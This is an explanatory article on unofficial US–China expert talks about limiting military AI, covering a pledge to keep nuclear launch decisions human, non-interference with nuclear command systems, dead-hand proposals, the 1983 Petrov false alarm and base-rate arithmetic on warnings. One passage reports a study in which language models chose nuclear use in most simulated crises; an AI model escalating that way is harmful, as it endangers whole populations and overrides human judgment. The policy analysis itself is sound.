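# Limits on military AI proposed in unofficial US–China expert talks

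## The unofficial talks and the systems they discussed

Since October 2019, American and Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers have met unofficially to discuss which military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) their countries should rule out. They have repeatedly discussed three restraints. A launch pledge would commit both countries to leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. A non-interference pledge would commit each country not to attack or disrupt the systems the other uses to detect missile attacks and command its nuclear forces. Narrower versions would prohibit only interference that uses AI. Limits on autonomous platforms would restrict operations near the rival's forces by uncrewed ships, submarines, aircraft and drones that can choose some of their own actions after activation. The launch pledge has made the most progress. The experts agreed on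 it among themselves, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in November 2024.

### Talks that governments can disown

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II dialogues are between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The website China-US Focus also describes an intermediate form, Track 1.5, in which serving officials meet with outsiders.

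Track II talks are attractive because officials don't have to take responsibility for the result. A retired general can suggest a limit on his own country's weapons without committing anyone, whereas the same suggestion from a serving official is in effect an offer, and the other side will remember it. R. David Edelman, a former US official with seven years in one of these dialogues, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore ideas and leave policy to governments, which keep "total deniability in the outcomes". Officials can adopt part of an idea or reject it. Another reason for holding unofficial talks, Edelman said, is that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies.

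The talks have little value unless their ideas reach people in office, and participants pass those ideas on informally. Before a round of talks in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials who handle policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One participant, a former senior US official who asked not to be named, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese participants did the same. The official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, but did not mind because intelligence reports would get the message home faster.

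Because the talks are deniable, a position that experts share binds neither government, and outsiders cannot tell how much official backing a Chinese professor or a retired American general has for it. The talks' influence is also hard to verify. The same former official told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the seven items that came out of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. That may well be right, but it comes from someone who had spent years on the talks. Most participants in the AI dialogues have been foreign-policy and military professionals, as China-US Focus points out, which is a drawback when so much of the argument depends on how AI systems fail.

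### The forums

The oldest relevant project dealt with hacking and hardly touched on AI. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint study of cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The two teams met in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai, held more than ten online seminars and revised the final text word by word in both languages. They consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, as well as researchers from the Chinese military's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The resulting paper, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues,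 2021), describes how a state that finds an intruder in these networks may assume the worst and escalate. A non-interference pledge is meant to reduce that danger.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organization based in Geneva, addressed AI weapons directly. For two years it brought together Chinese and American experts and an international delegation from Europe and Latin America to find common ground on limits before AI-enabled systems became so widespread that limits would be impractical. The participants produced a draft code of conduct, but the Centre does not claim that they agreed on a list of prohibitions. According to the Centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the goal was to determine "whether certain principles and limitations might be agreed". Its release note, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports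 only that experts thought considering restrictions of this kind could make the systems safer, which does not mean they accepted any. Neither description names a target, function or place that the draft would put off limits, so the code is poor evidence of expert agreement on any particular restraint.

Later talks turned from limits to testing. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on a white paper, which they finished in December 2024. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, lists the white paper's 22 recommended practices. None is an outright ban, though one calls for governments to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with such systems. Another, which bears on nuclear command, calls for testers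 to identify catastrophic errors that could occur in operation and plan how to prevent, detect and fix them, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems".

The Thailand meeting was part of a series that had moved from a voluntary code on autonomous weapons to standards for testing them. The former official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants had at first preferred broad principles. They changed their minds because scenarios, including a role-play of a fatal accident, showed that neither military would believe the other if it blamed an algorithm.

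The fullest public record comes from the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first round took place in October 2019, and the teams had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Several participants described the dialogue's working methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). At the start they published nothing. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought the memos on how AI fails were the most useful. He reasoned that if each country believes the other is ignoring these failures, both have an excuse to cut corners on safety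 and rush their own systems into service. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country was which. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

Participants spent a surprising amount of their effort on vocabulary. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and took part in the Thailand talks, recalled that an American would say "system" where the Chinese word came back as "platform", and that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams each published their own definitions instead of trying to negotiate common ones. The American definitions appeared in a glossary from Brookings (2024), and the Chinese in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).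 Progress was slow. At the February 2025 round, the teams proposed 20 AI risk terms and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Parallel glossaries are a modest result, but definitions matter because two governments that mean different things by "autonomous" could both sign a limit on autonomous weapons and then disagree about what they had promised.

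### "Off-limits areas"

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held their first three rounds of talks without publicity, in Beijing, in Munich and, after the pandemic stopped travel, online. In December 2020 their leaders, Fu Ying and John Allen, published a pair of essays. Fu, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, chaired the Tsinghua center. Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was then president of Brookings.

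Fu thought that a worldwide ban on weapons that find and kill people on their own was out of reach, and that the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable". If so, the remaining option is to rule out particular uses. In Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, she wrote that the teams had discussed how to draw the boundaries of "off-limits areas" for AI-enabled weapons. This loose phrase can cover targets that such weapons may not strike, places they may not enter and, by extension, tasks that AI itself may not perform, such as ordering a nuclear launch.

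Allen divided the discussions into four focus areas, and he wrote every one of them as questions:

- Off-limits targets. Do AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack? Should there be "AI-free zones" or other geographic restrictions?
- Proportionality and human oversight. How can countries avoid unintended escalation when they use AI-enabled platforms?
- Off-limits data. Should there be limits on the data used to train these weapons, or agreements not to corrupt the other side's data?
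- International norm-building. What part, if any, should the two countries play in setting rules for everyone else?

The teams affirmed much more general principles. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attackers must tell military from civilian targets) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain). They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. Both teams worried, for instance, that systems based on machine learning fail in unexpected ways and that their speed could make a conflict escalate quickly. Some ideas came from only one side. The Chinese team, for example, proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

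By the end of 2020, the two teams had not publicly put any target or place off limits. Nathan Gardels, editor of *Noema*, which published the essays, wrote in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that the teams had agreed on a set of concerns to define any future negotiations. Gardels also singled out nuclear command and control as an area where people worried about AI, but the points Allen listed as affirmed do not mention nuclear weapons. By the spring of 2024, the teams had made more progress. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American organizers reported a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons".

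### From sensor to launch

The word "final" does a lot of work in that sentence, because a good deal happens before a leader decides anything. In simplified form, the chain of nuclear command under attack has six steps:

1. Sensors. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the objects that follow.
2. Assessment. Computers and duty officers combine the data and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Together with the sensors, this makes up the early-warning system.
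3. Advice. Commanders and advisers brief the leader and set out the options.
4. Decision. The leader orders nuclear use or withholds it.
5. Transmission. Communications networks carry the order to the forces, with codes that prove it is genuine.
6. Launch. Crews check the order and fire.

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so the early steps of a response have to be quick. A fault or an intrusion can use up the remaining time. In September 2026, experts from a US–China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

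AI could be used at any of the six steps. A compendium hosted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), describes the benefits as better intelligence and a clearer picture of events, and the risks as unreliable outputs and new openings for cyberattack. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the report by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the difficulty goes well beyond who controls "the button", because AI is likely to be used at many points in a large system of people and machines.

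At each point a human can have one of three roles. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. A human out of the loop takes no part in the action. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, wrote in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that nuclear command and control must keep a human strictly in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics systems could in time run without one.

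Sun's formula is sensible for a radar that raises an alarm, but too loose for the launch itself. With a human only on the loop, a missile would fly unless somebody stopped it, so an officer who froze or lost communications would let a machine start a nuclear war. A launch pledge therefore requires a human in the loop. Sun acknowledges that even this may not ensure real control, because in many systems that nominally keep a person in or on the loop, that person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

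The launch pledge applies only to step four. A country could keep it and still use AI in its sensors, assessments and advice, and its leader could rely entirely on a machine's account of events. Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has nevertheless focused on this step. A separate March 2025 paper from SIPRI (2025) found that existing initiatives had dealt mainly with human control of nuclear decisions.

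A non-interference pledge covers the whole chain, but it restricts only what a rival may do to the chain, not how the owner runs it. A government could keep a human at step four and still break into the other side's early-warning network, so one pledge cannot replace the other. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who has led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, suggested adding a non-interference pledge to the launch pledge. His version, in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, would forbid only interference that uses AI. He presented it as his own proposal, not as a joint position of the two teams.

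Limits on autonomous platforms fall outside the nuclear command chain. A drone that fires on a patrol aircraft may have no connection to either country's nuclear command, but it could start a crisis in which leaders come to depend on that command. Kahl, again speaking for himself, proposed that both countries require a human to authorize any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, as when fighters intercept an aircraft or one warship shadows another. Allen asked about "AI-free zones", which would be stricter because they would govern where autonomous platforms may go as well as when they may fire.

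## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans

The April 2024 wording of the launch pledge requires that humans, "and not AI-enabled systems", control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Brookings did not explain the two teams' reasoning. Most of the arguments for and against the pledge come from outside analysts, many of whom were considering American or Russian weapons rather than a deal with China.

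### What the pledge forbids

The pledge bars a government from setting missiles to fire automatically when sensors report certain readings, and from authorizing a machine to weigh the evidence and order a strike. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American scholars of military technology, had already proposed much the same commitment for all nuclear powers in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), calling it strict human control over launch decisions. It would rule out "dead hand" systems, which retaliate automatically after an attack has killed a country's leaders, and "any other automatic trigger".

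Small differences in wording can change which systems a limit covers. In September 2026, AsiaOne reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had proposed a red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. A simple launch switch wired to earthquake sensors contains no AI, so a government could argue that Jiang's red line permits it. The 2024 wording avoids this problem because it requires a human decision regardless of the type of machine. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* is even more explicit and recommends a common understanding that launch decisions "should never be automated".

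Advance approval is a harder case. A president could approve a list of responses in advance, let a computer match one of them to an incoming attack, and insist that a human had decided. The word "final" seems to exclude this, since the computer would make the last judgment (that the attack is real and that this response fits it).

The pledge does not limit AI in warning and advice, or stop either country from building more warheads or striking first. The two countries also have not agreed on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states in general lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". Jiang wants the two countries to define meaningful human control together, which would go further than the parallel glossaries. The pledge also does not require humans to check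 what the command system reports or deal with technical faults, which the human in the loop has historically done, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

### Why a person should decide

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there are almost no examples of nuclear crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one, partly because those signals depend on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2021 that such systems can do well in the laboratory and then fail dramatically when conditions change. AI has become far more capable since then, but there are still almost no nuclear crises to train it on. Rivals would also try hard to fool any launch system with false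 data, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) counts among the main technical barriers to trusting one. The same article cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. That result is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of how a purpose-built military system would behave.

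Militaries tolerate failures in other new equipment because they can stop using it and repair it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has been launched. A single mistaken launch would probably provoke a counterattack, so even a very low error rate would be too high.

A person can also doubt the alarm. Officers know things that nobody thought to write into the procedure, such as how often the equipment has gone wrong and what a real attack would probably look like. Scharre and Horowitz contrast such an officer with a machine that keeps following its programming when the rules no longer make sense.

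Then there is responsibility, the other half of the experts' formula. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, borrowed a maxim from a 1970s IBM training document: a computer "can never be held accountable", so it must never make a management decision. Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, meant this partly as a moral point, but it has a practical side. Leaders who will have to answer for a launch, or just live with it, have a reason to hesitate. (The prospect of a trial after a nuclear war is admittedly remote.)

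Each government also benefits from the other's promise, even if it never wanted an automated launch system itself, because a faulty one in either country would endanger people in the other. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a state that wants human control for its own reasons may not need to verify its rivals' behavior before limiting itself.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, at the command center for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported an American intercontinental missile on its way, and then four more. The screen read "missile strike", and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. Soviet–American relations were already very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet pilots had shot down a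 Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. The protocol, as the Irregular Warfare Center describes it, was to report the alert up the chain of command immediately. Petrov later said that "every second of procrastination took away valuable time." Soviet strategy called for launching a counterattack on warning, before the incoming missiles landed.

Petrov concluded that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction, although accounts differ on exactly what he told his superiors and when. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive. An attack with only five missiles would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would still provoke retaliation. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had found nothing even after several minutes, though this was not proof because it could not detect missiles beyond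 the horizon. Investigators later traced the false readings to sunlight that high clouds had reflected toward the satellites during a rare alignment.

Suppose a fixed rule had replaced Petrov and required retaliation whenever the satellites reported missiles with the highest confidence. They did report missiles with that confidence, so the Soviet Union would have fired at a country that had not attacked it, and the rule would have worked as its designers intended. A rule that also required radar confirmation would have prevented the launch, but someone would have had to think of that requirement beforehand and accept a delay of several minutes. The next false alarm might still be one that nobody had anticipated.

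The episode supports human judgment better than it supports the launch pledge. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and people far above him would decide whether to launch. A government could replace officers like Petrov with software, pass the software's alarms to the leader, and still keep the pledge. Full human control of the final decision might not have prevented an attack if Petrov had declared the warning valid. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB counterintelligence chief, thought that Soviet leaders, who deeply distrusted Washington, might then have decided to attack first.

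Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* applies the same thought experiment to two other Cold War crises. In 1962, almost all of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and an AI system trained on the military doctrine of the time might have agreed with them. The commentary infers that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, which goes well beyond what the two teams agreed. In November 1983, Soviet forces readied real warheads in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated preparations for a nuclear attack. Leonard Perroots, an American general, realized what was happening and advised against loading real warheads in return. Nobody can know what an AI system would have done in either crisis, and in 1962 it was humans who recommended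 the strikes. The commentary acknowledges that a very good AI system might have seen the case for restraint, perhaps better than some people would.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The serious argument for automation rests on deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its rival that it would strike back. If the rival can kill the leaders before they give the order, which strategists call decapitation, the threat becomes much less credible. In the 1980s, the United States was deploying accurate submarine-launched missiles that could reach Soviet command posts with very little warning. The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, a backup command system that entered service in January 1985.

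Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, and David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, described a process that went roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If there are any, the system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and a set period passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that surviving officials can give the order.
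4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers decide whether to fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about whether Perimeter left the final launch decision to humans. One said that the system would launch everything automatically, and another said that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous. More recent accounts support the version with the duty officers. A fully automatic Perimeter would break the launch pledge. The version with duty officers arguably satisfies it because a human makes the final decision, though that decision would fall to a few officers underground with very little information.

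Scharre and Horowitz take the case for a dead hand seriously. Leaders who are certain their country would retaliate have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. If a ban took that certainty away, a government that feared decapitation might launch early, perhaps in response to a false alarm. Yarynich claimed that Perimeter had this benefit because an anxious leader could switch it on and wait instead of launching.

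This is a good argument for making retaliation certain, but a much weaker one for removing people from it. The officers in the bunker and the crews of missile submarines also help make retaliation certain. O'Brien suggested sending the crews to sea with a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions to open if the government at home has been destroyed. Officers might refuse to fire, which makes retaliation a little less certain, but a rival planning a decapitation strike could hardly count on them refusing.

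### The American "dead hand" proposal

The best-known American proposal argued instead that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin 2019) estimated that a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes to arrive, half as long as a land-based one. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. Under the plan, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which approved response was appropriate and order American forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would select the response based on its own assessment of the attack. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button.

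Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They also discussed three alternatives: building forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways; attacking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent; and placing American missiles near rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They were not mainly concerned with which option the country chose. They conceded that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it can learn the game Go, and that a six-minute deadline would remain a fundamental problem even with AI. But in March 2024 War on the Rocks, a national security website, published their article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

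In September 2019, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI and then head of its Joint AI Center, rejected the idea of a US "dead hand", a system for automated nuclear retaliation. Scharre and Horowitz quote his answer when asked about it as "No. We do not." He called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision".

O'Brien disputed the claim that warning times were shrinking. Russia's new Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle launched by a rocket, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, he wrote, so leaders would get more time, even if they could not tell where it would land. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast do threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades. AI Frontiers argues instead that hypersonic weapons maneuver around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them, which leaves less than ten minutes for a decision.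 The two accounts may be describing different sensors. Satellites should detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glide vehicle, but ground radar may not pick up the vehicle itself until late in its flight, so leaders would have early warning of an attack without knowing its target.

Even if the time to decide has shrunk to six minutes, a machine would have only six minutes of evidence to work with. In a war, unlike in Go, where every stone is visible, much of that evidence would be false or missing. O'Brien expects rivals to flood American sensors with misleading data before a conflict. Once it begins, they can attack the satellites and networks that gather and carry the real data.

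The time available to decide also depends partly on leaders' own choices. They have only minutes if they intend to launch on warning, but in other scenarios they may have days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Leaders have less need to retaliate before an attack lands if their forces and commanders can survive it. Mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, and mid-air refueling for the president's aircraft, which O'Brien also suggests, would reduce that urgency too. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. That is true, but retaliating sooner would not stop the missiles already in flight.

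### Does the pledge cost anything?

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons because they would never have considered doing so. If that is right, the promise gave up nothing. The evidence it offers is fairly strong. In the United States, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch, and the leadership wants AI to strengthen Beijing's control over military operations. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved nuclear decisions. Public requests are a poor guide to secret programs, but this finding is consistent with the other evidence.

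The agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), although governments can negotiate for a long time over something of little value. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the agreement with easing concern that major powers might consider automating launch decisions, and with showing that they could agree on the subject at all.

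Perimeter and the dead-hand articles are a better answer to the charge because they show that automatic launch is not unthinkable. The Soviet Union at least designed such a system, and two American specialists have publicly argued for one. The idea could become more attractive to a government that came to fear a strike on its leadership. A promise is also much easier to obtain while no government wants such a system than after one has built it.

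Because states give up little by keeping the pledge, they would also suffer little harm if the other side cheated. Scharre and Horowitz point out that most states would sign only if the commitment already matched their own procedures, and that a state that kept its word would not have given up a capability it wanted. But such a pledge would not change those procedures. The Brookings roadmap offered the launch pledge as an example of "tangible early wins", with harder work to follow on matters such as testing standards.

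People can also make nuclear war more likely while keeping every part of the pledge. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at the American research organization RAND, gave an example in a World Economic Forum article (2018). He said new AI capabilities might convince leaders that they would lose if they hesitated, and give them "itchier trigger fingers" even though humans were nominally still in control.

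### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles

The pledge is easiest to apply to ballistic missiles, which reach their targets soon after a human decides to launch them. An uncrewed bomber or submarine could patrol with a nuclear weapon for much longer. A leader might send one out with conditional orders and then lose contact, leaving its software to determine whether the conditions had been met. The pledge requires a human to make the final decision, but it does not specify where that person must be or how long before the attack they may decide.

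Scharre and Horowitz proposed a separate ban, under which nuclear powers would agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles designed to return, such as submarines, fighters and bombers, whether remotely operated or autonomous. Missiles, bombs and torpedoes would remain legal, since they have always traveled to their targets without a crew. A crew has physical access to the weapon, so somebody can still prevent its use if the software fails or an enemy hacks the communications link. As far as they knew in 2021, no nuclear power had deployed a nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicle of this kind, so none would have to give one up.

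American commanders have shown some sympathy for such a limit. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said that the service planned to put a crew on its new B-21 bomber. "I like the man in the loop," he said, particularly for an aircraft that would carry nuclear weapons. In a 2013 report, the Air Force doubted that it would consider drones for nuclear strikes even if it developed the necessary safeguards. Scharre and Horowitz caution that such statements may reflect bureaucratic interests as well as worries about stability.

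Russia is the bigger obstacle to a ban. Its military officials have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and some states may value such vehicles because they can stay in the air or hide at sea for long periods and so survive a first strike. Russia is also developing Poseidon, or Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Scharre and Horowitz mention it as an example of why a ban would be difficult, but their exemption for one-way weapons, read literally, would allow it. O'Brien calls it a torpedo, and it would explode at its target instead of returning. A limit on how long a nuclear weapon may travel beyond human control would address the danger more directly.

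An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Moscow. A later article in War on the Rocks urged the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on AI in nuclear systems and on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Neither the common understanding that Brookings reported in 2024 nor the sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed that November mentions such vehicles. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) quotes that sentence as affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could put a nuclear weapon on a drone and still say it was keeping its promise, as long as a person had given the order at some point.

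## How far to limit AI in early warning and advice to leaders

A leader can keep the launch pledge and still rely entirely on AI for information about an attack. It is harder to decide whether limits on AI in nuclear command should cover only the advice given to leaders, or also the assessment of warnings, or even the sensors.

### What governments have promised

Four official statements on human control of nuclear weapons differ by only a few words. In July 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration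 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In September 2024, governments at the REAIM summit on responsible military AI copied the three countries' wording into their Blueprint for Action. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

A promise about "informing" a president covers both assessments and advice. Whether it covers sensors is less clear. A satellite detects heat automatically, so the most the wording could require is that a person check the reading before anyone acts on it. Each government can also decide for itself which actions are "critical".

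| Statement | What humans must control | Sensors | Assessment | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute the president's decision, with a human in the loop | Only where "critical" | Yes | Yes |
| US–British–French commitment, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute the decision, with "human control and involvement" | Only where "critical" | Yes, but loosely | Yes, but loosely |
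| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | The same as the US–British–French commitment | Only where "critical" | Yes, but loosely | Yes, but loosely |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | No |

The word "loosely" is there because an officer who only watches a machine is arguably involved but not in the loop. Su and colleagues point out that the Blueprint does not specify what "human control and involvement" means.

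The Biden–Xi statement is the narrowest of the four, and the only one that China has joined. Chinese officials attended the REAIM summit, but China was not among the more than 60 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, that endorsed the Blueprint. A draft of the US's 2023 declaration on military AI included the broader wording, but American officials removed it because they had concluded from talks with allies that the subject needed "much more discussion". In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form.

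None of the four statements bars AI from any step. They require a person to be present, so a government could use AI at every step as long as someone signed off. The US–British–French paper also promises procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options. This promise does not mention AI, but it could matter more in practice, because an officer who has no time to check a machine's output is a weak safeguard.

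### Why a complete ban is unlikely

General Anthony Cotton, who oversaw American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command in 2024, wanted AI in NC3 mainly for speed. According to Saltini and Pan, he thought it could automate data collection, streamline processing and get information to allies faster. He also said that the military needed research on the "cascading effects of AI models" and on AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. Indirect use is easy to overlook. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports about a rival's troop movements, and the summary could end up in the president's briefing without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear command.

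Conventional forces already use AI to work faster and with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps find and identify targets. With Maven, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. Officers who have worked at that speed are unlikely to accept a much slower system for early warning, where time matters most.

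Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua fellow, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should take the possible benefits seriously. In his contribution to the report by Xiao and colleagues, he recommends dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks at each one, and agreeing on red lines that neither country would cross. Other Chinese scholars have expressed similar views. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by aisafetychina, reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included red lines for AI in nuclear command among the high-risk subjects suitable for US–China cooperation. She added that China would not accept being brought into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Neither the Chinese government nor the joint dialogue has adopted these scholars' views.

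### Why most alarms would be false

Some simple arithmetic shows why a leader should doubt even a very good warning system. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that:

- at any one assessment, the probability that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000;
- the system detects 99% of real attacks;
- when there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

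Now take ten million assessments. An attack is under way in 100 of them, and the system detects 99. In the other 9,999,900 there is no attack, but the system raises the alarm in about 10,000 of them anyway. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, which is about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

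The screen might not show any of this. It could read "attack detected, 99% detection rate", and the rate would be accurate, because the system does detect 99% of attacks. Its maker could also advertise that it was right 99.9% of the time, since it correctly reports no attack in almost every assessment. A president who saw either number would probably conclude that an attack was almost certain. In 1983, the Soviet computers gave their false warning the highest level of confidence.

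If anything, the example's 1 in 100,000 probability of attack is too high. At one assessment an hour, it would mean a nuclear attack about every 11 years. With a more realistic figure, an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

In a severe crisis, however, the danger of attack could be much higher. If it were 1 in 100, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. How far to trust the alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded. That estimate is a political judgment about another government, which no sensor can measure, and a leader who already expects war will find the alarm convincing whether or not the expectation is sound.

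A second warning system helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons. If such a system has the same error rates and also raises the alarm, the probability of an attack rises from about 1% to about 91%, even without a crisis. But two AI models trained on the same simulated attacks, or using data from the same satellite, could easily make the same mistake. The second alarm would then look like confirmation but add almost no evidence.

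The arithmetic also supports using AI in some parts of early warning. If better software cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, the chance that an alarm in the original example was real would rise from 1% to about 50%. That is still far too uncertain to justify launching missiles, but a complete ban would rule out the improvement. Software that combines all the evidence into a single high-confidence score is a bigger danger, because the officer cannot see which sensors disagree or how often the system has been wrong before.

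### Would a person catch the mistake?
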